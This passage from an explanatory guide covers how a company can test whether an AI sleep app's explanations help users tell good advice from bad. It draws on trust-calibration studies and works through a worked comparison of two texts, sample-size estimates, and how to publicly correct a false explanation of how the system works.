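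A specific warning has a better chance of affecting users' trust in the cases it applies to. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge 15 predictions by an AI system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. They compared five introductions to the system. One warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. Only this introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions made no reliable difference.

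The warning had a small effect compared with the cases themselves. Each participant saw one of five sets of predictions, and the set they saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction they had read. People also got no better at judging the system over the 15 cases. So the company shouldn't expect one sentence on a welcome screen to achieve much, and has another reason to put warnings next to the suggestions they concern.

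Google PAIR says that users who are told a prediction could be wrong may trust it less but use the product more over time, because they are less likely to over-trust it and be disappointed. That is plausible, but the team gives no figures for it. The sleep company could test it by comparing how many readers of each text still use the app after six months.

### Testing the text on users

Chromik and colleagues recommend comparing a new explanation with a placebic one, which gives an empty reason, as well as with no explanation. When Eiband and colleagues tested a nutrition app, more people reported trusting it when it gave empty reasons. The sleep company's test therefore needs at least three groups: one that sees no explanation, one that sees "We suggest this bedtime because our AI calculated it", and one that sees the rewritten text. If the rewritten text does better than no explanation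 but no better than the empty one, its content has made no difference.

The company also has to measure whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad. Google PAIR suggests asking people how much they trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with the explanation, but neither question measures this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both a language model's correct answers and its incorrect ones.

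Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used a better measure in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw the guesses of a simulated AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read bogus explanations, which ChatGPT had written around randomly chosen lines of the lyrics. When the AI disagreed with a participant and was right, people in both groups switched to its answer 11% of the time on average. When it disagreed and was wrong, they switched 9% of the time without explanations and 7% with them.

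People who had read the bogus explanations still reported slightly more trust in the AI. Only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and none of these differences was statistically significant, so the study is more useful for its method than for its results. It also suggests that a company can't rely on users to catch a false explanation. Participants had read that the AI worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but none of them pointed out that some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery.

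For the sleep app, the company could describe ten evenings to each participant, such as one when they left their phone in the kitchen after dinner, and show the bedtime the app would suggest for each. Sleep specialists would decide beforehand which suggestions were wrong. About four of the ten should be wrong, which is more than in real life, so that the company has enough wrong advice to measure. The company should tell participants that some suggestions are bad, even though this may make them more careful than usual. It should also recruit some night-shift workers.

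In the Eurovision study, Spillner and colleagues had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may be why so few switched. The app's users see the suggestion first, so participants in the test should too.

### Two texts that earn equal trust

Suppose the company tests two drafts and gets these results. The last two rows apply the percentages to 100 evenings, with the app giving good advice on 80 and bad advice on 20.

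| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Right advice followed | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong advice followed | 70% | 40% |
| Gap | 10 points | 35 points |
| Good suggestions followed in 100 evenings | 64 | 60 |
| Bad suggestions followed in 100 evenings | 14 | 8 |

A trust questionnaire can't distinguish between the two texts. Text A would score higher on a count of how often people follow the app, because its readers follow 78 suggestions and readers of Text B follow 68. But readers of Text A follow wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Readers of Text B miss four more good suggestions and follow six fewer bad ones, so Text B is better unless missing a good suggestion does more than one and a half times as much harm as following a bad one.

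The choice also depends on how often the app is right. If its advice were good on 95 evenings out of 100, Text B would stop its readers from following 4.75 good suggestions and only 1.5 bad ones. They would still be better calibrated, but Text A would do more good unless the harm from a bad suggestion were over three times the benefit from a good one, as it might well be for a user with untreated sleep apnoea.

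The company needs far fewer people to establish one of these differences than the other. If each person judges one suggestion of each kind, the number needed to read each text is roughly

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

where *p* is the average of the two percentages and *δ* is the difference between them, both written as decimals. For wrong advice, with 70% against 40%, this comes to 44 people. For right advice, with 80% against 75%, it is about 1,100. A small test could therefore show that Text B prevents over-reliance and still leave the company unsure whether it puts people off good advice.

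### Correcting an explanation that proves false

Suppose the company published the body-clock explanation two years ago, and its engineers have now tested the network on night-shift workers and found that the suggested bedtimes depend on how active people have been, not on their body clocks. The published guidance offers little help with correcting an explanation like this. The closest is Google PAIR's advice on errors in a system's output, which is to tell users how the company will deal with the problem, give them a way forward and stop it from happening again.

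The company will probably lose some trust by issuing a correction. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which people's trust in a model could fall when its explanations changed after an update. If the company tried to avoid this by quietly replacing the line in the next version of the app, people who had read the old line would go on acting on it.

The company should take the line down everywhere, including the app store, old advertisements and any instructions it gave the language model in its chat window. It should then write to everyone who may have seen the line, including people who have deleted the app. Some of them may have given up a useful product because they dictate their messages. The notice might read:

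> We told you that our AI reads your body clock from the way you type. We had not tested this claim when we made it, and it was wrong. Our tests now show that the AI responds mainly to how active you have been. The result of our trial has not changed. People who used the app slept 22 minutes longer on average than people who got standard advice. If you work nights, we advise against relying on the suggested bedtimes. If you let us record your typing because of what we told you, you can turn off the recording and delete the data here.

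The sentence about the trial is meant to keep users from doubting the app itself, as some patients doubted antidepressants when the serotonin story failed. The rest of the notice covers the decisions that the false line could have influenced. The company should turn off the typing permission and ask for it again, rather than leave it on until users object, because they gave it for a reason that turned out to be false.

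The new explanation needs the checks the old one should have had. "The AI responds mainly to how active you have been" is also a claim about how the system works, and a company embarrassed by its first explanation may rush to publish another. If the engineers had found only that nobody had tested the body-clock explanation, the company should admit that in the notice rather than call the explanation wrong.

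A few weeks after sending the correction, the company should ask a sample of recipients how they think the app works. If many still mention their body clocks, the correction hasn't reached them, and the company should add it to the screen where they first read the line.
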